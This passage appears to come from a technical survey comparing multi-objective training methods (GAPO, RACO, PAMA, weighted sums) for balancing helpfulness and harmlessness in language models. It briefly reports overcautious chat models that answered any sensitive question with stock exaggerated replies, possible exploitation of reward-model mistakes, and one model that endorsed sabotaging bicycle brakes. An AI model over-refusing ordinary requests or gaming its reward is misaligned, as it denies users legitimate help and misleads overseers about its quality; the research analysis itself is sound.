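On HH-RLHF, the model trained with GAPO scored higher on helpfulness than the model trained on helpfulness alone. A single-objective model's score is evidently not an upper limit on new prompts, so the distance to the single-objective models' scores is an unreliable measure of how much performance is lost by compromising between objectives.

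The main difficulty is that these scores come from the same reward and cost models that GAPO trained against, so the table measures success at the training task, including any success at exploiting the reward models' mistakes. For a more independent check, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each model's answers with the starting model's, using 129 ordinary prompts for helpfulness and 83 red-teaming prompts for harmlessness. GAPO with $p = 1$ did well on both. It also did much better than GAPO with $p = 2$, although the two versions had almost equal overall scores from the reward models.

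One of the paper's sample answers suggests that the helpfulness score can miss mathematical errors. Asked for the area of a 20-sided die, most of the models applied the formula for a flat polygon with 20 sides. GAPO at $p = 1$ correctly treated the die as 20 triangles, but miscalculated $20 \times \sqrt3/4$ as 43.3, when the right answer for edges of length one is about 8.7.

### User weights on normalised gradients

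GAPO has no place for a developer's preferred trade-off. P-GAPO, its extension, adds the normalised gradients with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ that the developer chooses:

$$d = w_1 \frac{g_1}{\|g_1\|} + w_2 \frac{g_2}{\|g_2\|} .$$

This looks like a weighted sum, but its ideal behaviour is quite different, as the following argument (again not in the paper) shows. Take weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, and let $\phi$ be the angle between the gradients. The helpfulness loss falls at the rate

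$$g_1 \cdot d = \|g_1\|\,(0.8 + 0.2\cos\phi) \;\ge\; 0.6\,\|g_1\| .$$

This is positive at every angle, so the heavier objective improves at every small step until its own gradient vanishes. The harmlessness loss falls only when $0.2 + 0.8\cos\phi$ is positive, which holds for angles up to about 104 degrees. At a compromise where the gradients point in opposite directions, the two unit vectors cancel only if their weights are equal. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the model keeps moving towards the helpfulness specialist.

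In the example with $L_1 = \tfrac12\theta^2$ and $L_2 = \tfrac12(\theta - 1)^2$, the weights control how fast P-GAPO trains and which end of the interval from 0 to 1 it reaches, but not where between the ends it stops. The weighted sum with weights 0.8 and 0.2 has its minimum at $\theta = 0.2$, but P-GAPO with the same weights passes that point and continues to $\theta = 0$, the best point for helpfulness. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 also lead to $\theta = 0$, but more slowly. With equal weights, P-GAPO is the same as GAPO at $p = 1$, and it stays wherever it enters the interval.

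Real runs stop after a fixed number of steps, and their gradients are noisy. Noise may actually help. In a large model, sampling noise often makes up most of a mini-batch gradient's length, so dividing by the length is nearly the same as dividing by the noise level $\sigma_i$. The average update is then roughly

$$\frac{w_1}{\sigma_1}\, g_1 + \frac{w_2}{\sigma_2}\, g_2 ,$$

which is the gradient of an ordinary weighted sum. If both gradients are equally noisy, training heads for the trade-off the developer chose. If the harmlessness gradient is twice as noisy, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 act like 0.89 and 0.11.

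Li and colleagues trained P-GAPO with helpfulness weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and compared it with PPO on a weighted sum of the rewards. P-GAPO generally did better at 0.4 and 0.6, and slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8. They attribute the worse results to the fact that the weighted sum optimizes the main objective more directly. Both methods clearly beat averaging the parameters of the two specialist models. These scores also came from the reward models used in training.

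### Clipping CAGrad's correction

Chen and colleagues designed RACO, their version of CAGrad for DPO losses, to avoid overcorrection. CAGrad can give most of its correction to an objective that the user considers unimportant. RACO finds CAGrad's correction weights $p$ as usual and then cuts each one down to the user's weight:

$$\tilde p_i = \min(p_i, w_i), \qquad \tilde g = \tilde p_1 g_1 + \tilde p_2 g_2, \qquad d = g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{\tilde g}{\|\tilde g\|} .$$

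The last formula rescales the clipped mixture to the full correction radius, so clipping changes the correction's direction but not its length. Ordinary gradient clipping, by contrast, limits a gradient's length.

Suppose the helpfulness and harmlessness gradients are perpendicular and have length one, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and $c = 0.8$. The correction weights are then about 0.08 for helpfulness and 0.92 for harmlessness. Clipping lowers the harmlessness weight to 0.2 and leaves the helpfulness weight unchanged, so the ratio of harmlessness to helpfulness drops from 11.5 to 2.5. These figures are an illustrative calculation, not results from the paper. The last two columns rescale every update to length one.

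| Update | Helpfulness loss falls at | Harmlessness loss falls at | Helpfulness, same length | Harmlessness, same length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| CAGrad | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| CAGrad with clipping | 1.05 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.61 |

CAGrad improves both losses equally despite the four-to-one preference for helpfulness, and it does this even though the gradients here don't conflict. Clipping restores part of the preference. Much of its apparent advantage over the weighted sum on both objectives comes from taking a longer step. When the steps are equally long, the weighted sum lowers the helpfulness loss fastest, as expected from its weights.

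Clipping objective $i$ changes the ratio of the correction weights by a factor of $p_i / w_i$. That factor is at most 2 with equal weights, 5 when the lighter objective has weight 0.2, and 20 when it has weight 0.05. But clipping has no effect when CAGrad's correction is most one-sided, with all of $p$'s weight on one objective, because the rescaling undoes it. For example, with the toy gradients $(4,0)$ and $(-1,1)$, equal weights and $c = 0.5$, the whole correction goes to harmlessness with or without clipping.

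### What the acceleration theorem measures

RACO's convergence theorem is the same as CAGrad's, because clipping keeps the update within the correction radius. Chen and colleagues trained their models with mini-batches, but they state that they have no convergence theorem for that case and that proving one would require controlling how sensitive clipping is to noise.

Their second theorem is specific to clipping with two objectives. Let $\rho$ be the cosine of the angle between the correction and the reference gradient $g_0$. If the weighted loss is smooth with constant $\ell$, one step lowers it by at least $\eta\|g_0\|^2\,\Gamma(\rho)$, where

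$$\Gamma(\rho) = 1 + c\rho - \frac{\ell\eta}{2}\big(1 + c^2 + 2c\rho\big) .$$

For $\eta < 1/\ell$ this guarantee improves as $\rho$ grows. The direction of a mixture depends only on the ratio of its weights, and the mixture points along $g_0$ when that ratio is $w_1/w_2$. Clipping moves the ratio towards $w_1/w_2$ without overshooting, so $\rho$ can only increase. In the worked example, $\rho$ rises from 0.33 to 0.59.

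This result compares the guaranteed decrease in the weighted loss over a single step from the same point, although the paper describes it as an acceleration. The best possible value is $\rho = 1$, where the correction points along $g_0$ and the method becomes plain gradient descent with steps $1 + c$ times as long. With $\eta = 1/(2\ell)$, the worked example gives $\Gamma \approx 0.72$ for CAGrad, 0.75 for plain descent, 0.82 with clipping, and 0.99 for plain descent with the longer step. By this measure, clipping helps because it undoes part of what CAGrad added.

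A toy example in the paper's appendix suggests the same conclusion. It has two prompts, and the objectives favor opposite answers on both. The user puts weight 0.05 on the first objective and 0.95 on the second.

| Method | First loss (weight 0.05) | Second loss (weight 0.95) | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Weighted sum, 1 step | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| CAGrad, 1 step | 1.39 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
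| CAGrad with clipping, 1 step | 1.51 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Weighted sum, 100 steps | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| CAGrad, 100 steps | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| CAGrad with clipping, 100 steps | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Chen and colleagues use the example to show, correctly, that clipping reduces the weighted loss faster than CAGrad does. But CAGrad's first step improves both losses, while the first clipped step worsens the lower-weighted objective more than a plain gradient step does. After 100 steps, plain descent has the lowest weighted loss, and clipping is between the other two methods on every measure. Whether clipping is an improvement therefore depends on how much protection the lower-weighted objective deserves.

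### RACO on BeaverTails

To test RACO on helpfulness and harmlessness, Chen and colleagues trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 and Gemma 3, each with about 4 billion parameters. After first training the base models to answer questions using BeaverTails examples, they trained all the parameters of each model at five helpfulness weights from 0.2 to 0.8. They compared RACO with DPO on a weighted sum of the losses and with AMoPO, which adapts the weights on several preference losses and needs no reward model.

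A reward model and a cost model, neither used in training, scored the finished models. These scores are therefore less circular than GAPO's, although the scoring models and the training data come from the same research programme and may share its labelling errors. The paper plots the scores but does not tabulate them. According to Chen and colleagues, RACO reached a better trade-off on all four models, and on Qwen3 Base and Gemma 3 Instruct it was the only method that consistently balanced the two objectives. At high harmlessness weights, RACO was much more helpful than its competitors but slightly less harmless, so neither RACO nor any competitor was better on both objectives.

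They also asked GPT-5.1 to choose between RACO's answers and each competitor's, and told it to put harmlessness first. The table gives RACO's win rates in per cent, and the numbers in the headings are the weights on helpfulness.

| Model | Against weighted sum, 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Against AMoPO, 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Instruct | 63.9 | 50.6 | 53.0 | 78.9 | 59.0 | 66.3 |
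| Qwen3 Base | 57.8 | 64.5 | 53.6 | 43.4 | 49.4 | 54.2 |
| Gemma 3 Instruct | 47.6 | 48.8 | 54.8 | 45.8 | 47.0 | 63.9 |
| Gemma 3 Base | 57.8 | 59.0 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

RACO won more than half the time in ten of the twelve comparisons with the weighted sum, with an average win rate of about 57%. It did so in eight of the twelve comparisons with AMoPO, where its average win rate was about 60%.

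The win rates suggest that the test used the 83 red-teaming prompts from Safe RLHF. Apart from small rounding differences, each rate is a whole or half number of wins out of 83, with ties counted as half. If so, each win rate has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, and only three of the comparisons with the weighted sum are further than that from 50%. The general pattern in RACO's favour is more persuasive than any single result, but the twelve comparisons reuse the same prompts, so they aren't independent tests.

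RACO could also win simply because it moved further towards harmlessness than the user asked. The judge favours harmlessness, and CAGrad's correction tends to favour whichever objective is doing worse, which at a helpfulness weight of 0.8 is often harmlessness. A weighted sum with a slightly lower helpfulness weight might have done the same. Comparing whole fronts, rather than models trained with the same nominal weights, avoids this problem.

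In one sample, Chen and colleagues gave versions of Gemma 3 Base, trained at a helpfulness weight of 0.8, a message from someone who planned to sabotage another person's bicycle brakes. The AMoPO model called it a great plan. The weighted-sum model advised against it but then digressed into suggestions about bicycle maintenance. The RACO model told the user not to do it and suggested talking to the person or reporting the problem. RACO's answer is clearly the best of the three, but one would also expect it from a model trained with more weight on harmlessness.

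### Where the clipping was tested

Chen and colleagues compared RACO with and without clipping on summaries of Reddit posts, not on safety data. The two objectives were quality, as judged by people, and brevity, for which the shorter summary always counted as better. The quality and brevity labels conflicted in 60% of about 93,000 pairs. The researchers measured how strongly the trained model favoured the preferred summary over the rejected one on held-out pairs.

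With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, unclipped CAGrad gave a large correction weight to the lighter objective. Clipping reduced that weight, and the model then did better on both objectives. This result is stronger than the theorem's guarantee, which doesn't cover the lighter objective. The improvement was largest at the extreme weights and small near equal weights. Chen and colleagues attribute this to clipping occurring less often at balanced weights. Under their formula, though, clipping changes the correction whenever both correction weights are positive and differ from the user's. The improvement is more likely small because each cut is smaller: at equal weights, clipping can change the ratio of the correction weights by a factor of at most 2.

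The test used log-probabilities on recorded summaries, which avoids the noise of an AI judge but doesn't measure what the model writes. The BeaverTails experiments compare complete RACO with other methods, so it is still unknown whether clipping itself helps with helpfulness and harmlessness.

In the same task, they tried correction radii of 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45 on Qwen3. A larger radius gave slightly better and slightly longer summaries. The range tested is narrow compared with the 0.4 to 0.8 they used across models.

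### Choosing weights without gradients

He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, propose PAMA, a method meant to avoid comparing gradients. They calculate that with 10 objectives and $10^{10}$ parameters, MGDA needs about $10^{12}$ operations to find its weights, while PAMA needs about ten. This difference is small compared with the computation in a training step. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token, so $10^{12}$ operations would process about 17 tokens, and a batch contains many thousands. PAMA's larger saving comes from avoiding the separate gradient that MGDA computes and stores for each objective.

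PAMA works with advantages. In PPO, an advantage estimates how much better an action turned out than the model's average from the same position, where an action is the choice of the next token. PPO makes actions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. PAMA replaces every negative advantage with zero. For a single action, the gradients of all the objectives are then multiples of one vector, and finding their shortest combination becomes a problem about the advantages $A_i$ alone:

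$$\min_{\lambda}\; \Big(\sum_i \lambda_i A_i\Big)^2, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1 .$$

No $A_i$ is negative, so the solution puts all the weight on the smallest one. Training therefore reinforces a token in proportion to that value, and not at all if any objective's advantage was zero or negative.

From this, He and Maghsudi derive a theorem that PAMA converges to a Pareto-stationary point. They write the bound for one action and state that leaving out the average over actions doesn't affect the derivation. The following counterexample, which is not theirs, suggests that it does. An answer to one prompt has advantages of 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and an answer to a second prompt has advantages of 0 and 1. The smaller advantage is zero both times, so PAMA makes no update. But if each prompt has its own parameter, making both answers more likely improves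 both objectives. The two objectives' gradients are nonzero and perpendicular, so no convex combination of them is zero and the point is not Pareto-stationary.

Choosing one set of weights for a whole batch from the average clipped advantages would not fix the argument. Those averages are normally all positive, so a single objective would get all the weight. The update would follow only that objective's gradient, which can raise the other objective's loss.

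Removing the negative advantages also changes what training optimises. Suppose a model chooses equally often between two opening phrases. The first leads to a reward of 10 in one case out of ten and −2 otherwise, for an average of −0.8. The second always gives 0. The overall average reward is −0.4, so the first phrase's advantage is 10.4 or −1.6, and the second's is 0.4. PPO makes the first phrase less likely, since its average advantage is −0.4. With negative values set to zero, the first phrase's average advantage becomes 1.04 against the second's 0.4, and training makes the first phrase more likely. This is the wrong bias for harmlessness, because training can favour an opening that usually leads to harm if a few of the answers that follow it are very good.

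The theorem also allows learning rates from 0 to $2/\ell$ inclusive, but it fails at both ends. At 0 the parameters never change, and at $2/\ell$ gradient descent on $\tfrac12\ell\theta^2$ alternates between $\theta$ and $-\theta$ forever.

PAMA can still perform well in practice. In one experiment, GPT-2 with 125 million parameters learned to continue film reviews under two rewards, for positive sentiment and length. Over eight runs, PAMA scored higher on each reward than either PPO with a fixed weighted sum of the rewards or an approximate form of MGDA. A long, enthusiastic review satisfies both rewards, so this is a weak test of how PAMA handles conflicting rewards. He and Maghsudi also trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They list harmlessness, humour, sentiment and length as rewards, but not helpfulness.

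### Weights from gradients and losses

MGDA-Decoupled, a method by Vári-Kakas and colleagues, divides each gradient by its loss before computing MGDA's weights. It was the fastest method on their toy problem with a shared optimum. DPO has two features that the toy problem lacks, both of which follow from the formulas, and they make the same advantage less likely on a language model.

All DPO losses start at the same value, and dividing all the gradients by the same number doesn't change the weights MGDA gives them, so the first update is identical to MGDA's. The methods diverge only as the losses become unequal.

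The second feature concerns the end of training. Dividing by the loss prevents a stall when an objective's loss and gradient vanish together, as they do in the toy problem. But with noisy labels, a DPO loss doesn't approach zero. If people prefer the safer of two answers 74% of the time, the lowest possible loss on that pair is about 0.57. As harmlessness training nears that minimum, its gradient vanishes but its loss doesn't, so their ratio falls to zero. MGDA-Decoupled then gives harmlessness almost all the weight, the combined update shrinks toward zero, and training on helpfulness stalls as it does under MGDA.

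Vári-Kakas and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2b-it, with 2.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts with four rated answers each. They took four objectives from the ratings: following instructions, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. They did not include harmlessness, although it is the paper's main example of a conflicting objective. GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with the highest-rated answers in the dataset. The table gives the results for Gemma as the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

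| Training | Following instructions | Honesty | Helpfulness | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.7 | 5.1 | 17.7 | 11.3 |
| Equal weights | 5.9 | 5.2 | 19.1 | 11.9 |
| GroupDRO | 5.3 | 6.3 | 18.9 | 11.4 |
| MGDA-Normalised | 4.7 | 5.1 | 17.9 | 11.0 |
| MGDA-Decoupled | 6.6 | 5.6 | 19.4 | 12.2 |

When GPT-4o judged overall quality, MGDA-Decoupled improved on the starting model by 2.3 percentage points and was the only method with a statistically significant gain. It led equal weights by 0.3 to 0.7 points on the separate objectives. The fact that only its gain was significant doesn't establish that it differs significantly from the other methods.

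The small effects may be due more to the training than to the choice of weights. Both models were already instruction-tuned. DPO ran for one pass over the data with a small learning rate and a high KL coefficient of 0.5, which the researchers needed to keep training stable. None of the methods moved Gemma far from where it started.

The order changed on Qwen, where MGDA-Normalised scored 0.3 to 1.1 points higher than MGDA-Decoupled on honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. With Gemma, MGDA-Normalised had barely improved on the starting model. Only two small models were tested, and differences of this size are too inconsistent between them to favour either way of scaling the gradients.

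## Whether a fixed weighted sum does as well

Papers that propose multi-objective gradient methods usually begin with the weaknesses of the weighted sum, and Vári-Kakas and colleagues list three. A weighted sum may fail to find some balanced models whatever the weights, because their results lie on a non-convex part of the Pareto front (the results that Pareto-optimal models achieve). Good weights are hard to pick in advance, and poor ones favour whichever objective is easier to improve. Even with good weights, an objective with a dominant gradient can stall training. Mao and colleagues add that summing gradients lets a preference objective interfere with core abilities such as accuracy.

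If the first claim is true, no amount of tuning can make the weighted sum do as well. The other claims are about how training goes in practice, so experiments can test them.

### Why mixing answers makes the front convex

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. Complying earns a helpfulness reward of 10 and a harmlessness reward of 0, refusing earns 0 and 10, and a partial answer earns 4 and 4. With weight $w$ on helpfulness, the weighted rewards are $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4. One of the first two is always at least 5, so the partial answer never has the highest weighted reward.

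But a language model samples its answers, so it can comply half the time and refuse half the time. This mixture averages 5 on both rewards, which dominates the partial answer. If such mixtures are allowed, the partial answer is no longer Pareto-optimal, so it doesn't matter that the weighted sum misses it.

The same argument works in general. Call any assignment of probabilities to answers a policy $\pi$. Its expected reward on objective $i$ is

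$$J_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r_i(x,y),$$

which is linear in the probabilities. Mixing two policies in proportions $t$ and $1-t$ gives another policy, with rewards

$$J_i\big(t\pi_a + (1-t)\pi_b\big) = t\,J_i(\pi_a) + (1-t)\,J_i(\pi_b).$$

If two reward pairs are attainable, every pair on the line between them is too, so the attainable set is convex. No attainable pair is higher on both rewards than a Pareto-optimal pair $J^*$, so the attainable set does not overlap the quadrant above and to the right of $J^*$. A straight line can separate two convex sets that do not overlap, and here it must pass through $J^*$. The line has the form $w_1J_1 + w_2J_2 = \text{constant}$, and neither weight can be negative because the quadrant extends without limit in both directions. So $J^*$ maximises the weighted sum with these weights.

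Language models write one token at a time, but suitable next-token probabilities can produce any distribution over complete answers. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove a more general result that also covers agents able to return to the same state many times. With finitely many states and actions, the attainable values form a convex set, even if the policy depends only on the current state. Every Pareto-optimal value is optimal for some weighted sum. They note that researchers had believed for more than a decade that these sets were irregular.

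The argument also holds with a KL penalty. KL divergence is convex in the policy's probabilities, so a mixture of two policies has a penalised reward at least as high as the average of theirs. For DPO, the policy can be written as proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^h$, where $h$ is any function of the prompt and answer. Every margin is linear in $h$ and the loss is convex in the margin, so averaging two such functions gives losses no higher than the average of their losses. If every policy is attainable, weighted sums therefore reach the whole front for DPO too.

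### Ties, and what counts as balance

A weighted sum can reach the whole front without giving fine control over where on it training ends. In the three-answer example, always complying is optimal for any helpfulness weight above 0.5, and always refusing for any weight below it. At exactly 0.5, every mixture of the two is tied, so training could end at any of them. Lu and colleagues find that this is typical, because almost all weights lead to policies with no randomness. To fix this, they add a strongly concave term to the reward, such as the entropy of the action probabilities. Each set of weights then has a single best value, which changes continuously with the weights.

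A KL penalty has a similar effect. If the reference model complies half the time, a helpfulness weight of 0.51 gives a 55% chance of complying at $\beta = 1$ and 88% at $\beta = 0.1$. A weaker penalty makes the result more sensitive to the weights.

Few developers would consider it a good balance to give out a drug recipe half the time and refuse the other half. Someone who prefers the partial answer disagrees with the average rewards. Applying MGDA to the same averages would not resolve that disagreement, but changing the reward can. If complying earned −10 for harmlessness instead of 0, the partial answer would be optimal for any helpfulness weight between 0.6 and 0.7.

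### When one network cannot mix

The proof assumes that every policy is attainable, but training searches only the policies that one network can represent. Suppose an answer has two parts, and a very limited model complies in each part independently with the same probability $p$. An answer that complies throughout earns a helpfulness reward of 1, one that refuses throughout earns a harmlessness reward of 1, and an answer that does half of each earns nothing. The expected rewards are $p^2$ and $(1-p)^2$, so every $p$ is Pareto-optimal for this model. The weighted sum

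$$w\,p^2 + (1-w)(1-p)^2$$

is bowl-shaped in $p$, so its maximum is at $p = 0$ or $p = 1$, and no weight selects $p = \tfrac12$.

The two gradients are opposed at every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, so MGDA can end at $p = \tfrac12$ only if it starts there. CAGrad with $c$ below 1 can settle only at stationary points of the weighted sum, so it has no advantage here. A different single objective would reach $p = \tfrac12$. Tchebycheff scalarisation, which *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) lists among existing methods for language models, focuses on whichever weighted objective is doing worst. Here that means maximising the smaller of the two rewards, which gives $\tfrac14$ on each objective. A developer could do better by training one model at $p = 0$ and another at $p = 1$, then choosing between them at random for each request, which averages $\tfrac12$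 on both objectives.

Real language models are far more flexible than this one. Li and colleagues' scores for GAPO suggest a front that bulges outwards. Choosing at random between their two specialists would average about 1.2 for helpfulness and 0.6 for harmlessness on PKU-SafeRLHF, whereas GAPO at $p = 1$ scored above 7 on both. It also has the highest weighted score of the models they compared for every helpfulness weight from about 0.26 to 0.85. These scores are therefore no evidence that training on a weighted sum cannot produce balanced models.

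Training may still fail to find them, because any of these methods can stop at a poor stationary point. The convexity proof doesn't show which method reaches better points.

### A network whose front has dents

Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, work out when weighted sums miss part of the Pareto front for two-layer linear networks that learn several regression tasks from the same inputs through a shared hidden layer. The tasks compete for capacity only when there are fewer hidden units than tasks. Otherwise, the network can fit every task as well as any linear model can, so there is no trade-off.

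For a model with a single hidden unit, weighted sums reach the whole Pareto front if the signs of some tasks' best separate predictions can be flipped so that no two tasks' predictions have a negative inner product. Otherwise, under some technical assumptions, weighted sums miss part of the front. If the predictions are drawn at random from a symmetric distribution, the chance that such sign flips exist shrinks exponentially with the square of the number of tasks.

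With two tasks, however, the condition always holds, because flipping one sign removes the only negative inner product. An ellipse also shows this geometrically. It is traced by the amounts of each task that the hidden unit explains as its direction rotates, and weighted sums reach every point on its upper-right edge. In this model, the failure can therefore occur only with three or more objectives, not with helpfulness and harmlessness alone.

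Hu and colleagues tested the theory on three robot-arm tasks that violate the condition. They trained 100,000 networks on weighted sums of the task losses, with randomly chosen weights, and the results clustered near solutions that favoured one or two tasks. MGDA and a cheaper variant each found a balanced solution that none of the weighted sums reached. Unlike language-model training, these runs used exact gradients and continued until convergence. Hu and colleagues do not endorse either method. They say their work does not refute experiments in which weighted sums did well, and they call for a theory that explains those experiments.

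### Tuned weights in multi-task learning

In 2022, Kurin and colleagues tested the simplest fixed weighted sum, equal weights, on images of faces, street scenes and overlapping digits, and on simulated robot tasks. They added standard techniques from single-task training, such as dropout and weight decay. No multi-task optimiser consistently beat equal weights. Earlier papers had reported an advantage for PCGrad on the robot tasks, but it disappeared after Kurin and colleagues stabilised the equal-weights baseline, partly by changing how they normalised rewards.

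Kurin and colleagues' face experiments are also relevant to the claim that dominant gradients stall training. Without regularisation, equal weighting quickly drove every task's training loss towards its minimum. The difficulty on that dataset was overfitting, not optimisation. They do not rule out settings where equal weights fail.

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, also varied the weights. They trained models to translate English into two languages at once, and kept the models small so that the languages would compete for capacity. They traced the weighted-sum front with 54 models, using nine proportions of French from 10% to 90% and six learning rates for each. They compared this front with MGDA, PCGrad and three other methods, using the same batch size and number of steps.

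For French with Chinese and French with German, every multi-task method produced results on the weighted-sum front. In most runs, the weights these methods computed barely changed during training, so the methods acted much like a fixed weighted sum. French with Romanian was different because Romanian had only 610,000 examples and French had 41 million. A weighted sum with a split of about 30 to 70 gave the best test loss on both languages, while the multi-task methods stayed near equal weights and generalised worse.

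The two studies differ on equal weights. On street scenes, Kurin and colleagues found that no method clearly beat equal weights. Xin and colleagues found that most of the best trade-offs on that dataset came from weights below 0.2 on segmentation, whose loss is about ten times as large as the depth loss. The CAGrad experiments on street scenes used the plain average as the baseline, so poor weights may account for some of CAGrad's large advantage there.

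Poor tuning can also create apparent gains. Xin and colleagues simulated searches that tried only three widely spaced learning rates. Shifting those three values changed the best result 6 to 7 times as much as changing the random seed did. On the face dataset, published error rates ranged from 8.71% to 9.99% for a weighted sum and from 8.25% to 10.82% for MGDA. Xin and colleagues measured 9.23% and 9.53% in their own tests, a much smaller difference than the spread between papers.

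None of these experiments used preference data, and Xin and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold for reinforcement learning. Kurin and colleagues' robot experiments are some evidence that the findings do hold there.

### Comparisons on language models

Newer work on language models supports adaptive methods more strongly, but against weaker baselines. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) uses gradients to adjust the reward weights during training. It reports better fronts than PAMA and fixed weights under two reinforcement-learning algorithms, GRPO and REINFORCE. Under a third, RLOO, the gains were in conciseness and clarity.

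Vári-Kakas and colleagues tried only equal weights, as a neutral baseline for four objectives with no natural ranking. Their method did slightly better than this baseline, but other fixed weights might have matched it.

The RACO experiments are closer to a fair test because both methods used the same weights. However, only RACO had an extra setting to tune, its correction radius. No published comparison on helpfulness and harmlessness appears to have searched equally thoroughly over weights, learning rates and method-specific settings for each method.

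### What separate gradients cost

A weighted sum needs only one gradient, whereas MGDA and CAGrad normally need one per objective. For a model with 7 billion parameters stored at 2 bytes each, every extra gradient takes 14 GB of memory.

How much extra computation separate gradients need depends on the data. When both labels belong to the same pair of answers, as in BeaverTails, a weighted sum needs one forward pass through the network and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. Separate gradients need a second backward pass. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the total rises from the equivalent of about three forward passes to five. In HH-RLHF, the helpfulness and harmlessness conversations are separate, so any method has to process both sets, and separate gradients mainly need more memory.

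The measured slowdown from multi-objective gradient methods varies widely. In the translation experiments, training slowed from 11.52 steps per second with a weighted sum to 4.81 with MGDA. Xin and colleagues found that a weighted-sum model four times as deep still ran faster than MGDA, at 5.48 steps per second, and gave a better trade-off at every weighting. The slowdown can be much larger with more objectives. Kurin and colleagues found PCGrad about 35 times slower than equal weighting on the 40 face tasks. On 50 robot tasks, equal weighting took about 15 hours, while PCGrad and MGDA each took more than a week.

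Searching for weights also takes a lot of computing time. At the speeds reported for translation, nine weighted-sum runs take about as long as four MGDA runs. If any reasonable compromise will do, one MGDA run may be faster than a search over weights. But a developer who wants a particular balance might not get it from MGDA, and RACO needs weights as well.

Several shortcuts reduce the computation needed for separate gradients but weaken the guarantees. GAPO uses only the last layer's gradients, and the dynamic-weighting method uses only the middle layers'. Other implementations take gradients with respect to a shared layer's outputs, called activations, instead of the parameters. Suppose the toy gradients $(4,0)$ and $(-1,1)$ are taken with respect to two activations, and changing the first parameter changes the first activation three times as much. The true parameter gradients are then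 $(12,0)$ and $(-3,1)$. MGDA's weights for the activations, 3/13 and 10/13, combine these into $(0.46, 0.77)$, and a step against this combined gradient raises the harmlessness loss at rate 0.62.

He and Maghsudi's method, PAMA, needs no separate gradients, but its convergence proof has the gap described earlier. Methods that adjust the weights on the rewards can also avoid separate gradients. For example, COVER, from *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, updates each objective's weight using a covariance signal for that objective.

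### Designing a fair comparison

A fair test would give each method the same total compute, divided in whatever way suits that method. The time a weighted sum saves on gradients could go towards longer training or more weights. Runs used to tune settings specific to one method should count towards that method's total. If RACO is run with three correction radii at each of five weights, the weighted sum should be run with fifteen weights. Both methods also need a closely spaced search over learning rates, because extra seeds cannot make up for a poorly tuned baseline.

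The comparison should cover the whole Pareto front, because a ranking based on one weighted average can reflect the evaluator's choice of weights more than the quality of the algorithm. In the translation experiments, MGDA beat PCGrad when French counted for 90% of the score, but PCGrad won at equal weighting. For helpfulness and harmlessness, the comparison should also include each model's KL divergence from the reference model, so that a method does not win merely by moving further from it.

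Each selected setting should then be run with several seeds, and the methods should be compared with each other as well as with the starting model. Selection and final scoring should use different prompts. In Xin and colleagues' face experiments, the weighted sum's error was 8.73% on the data used for selection but 9.23% on new data. It takes about 400 prompts to reduce the margin of error on a win rate near 50% to 5 percentage points, which is less than half the margin in the RACO comparisons.

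The final judges should be people or models that were not involved in training or tuning. They should score helpfulness and harmlessness separately, unlike the judge in the RACO comparisons, which put harmlessness first.

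## How far helpfulness and harmlessness conflict in practice

Even a fair comparison of algorithms would not show how much helpfulness a developer has to give up for a safer model. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because some requests have no answer that is both fully helpful and safe. The rest comes from the data, labels, training procedure or scoring, and developers can often reduce it without changing the optimiser.

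### Anthropic's experiments in 2022

Bai and colleagues first measured the conflict in preference models, their term for reward models. They trained models of several sizes on mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness data, varying the proportions in steps of 10% and keeping the total at 42,000 comparisons. Models trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other.

A model that had learned nothing about harmlessness would pick the right answer half the time, so a model that scores below that has learned to favor the wrong one. Presumably the helpfulness data taught it to prefer the more obliging answer, which is usually the worse one when someone is trying to get a harmful response.

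The helpfulness and harmlessness datasets contain different prompts, so one model can get both right by preferring helpful answers when a request is ordinary and refusals when it is dangerous. Models trained on mixtures of the two learned to do this, and larger models did it better. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight on the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. They suggest that large models are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones. The conflict was fairly specific to these two objectives, since adding data on summarisation did not make the large preference models worse.

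Early in the project, many of the chat models answered any remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated reply, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed mild displeasure. Their harmlessness scores were near the top of the range found in the training data, while their helpfulness scores were ordinary. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. A model can probably get a very good harmlessness score just by recognising harmful requests and replying with something like "I can't answer that".

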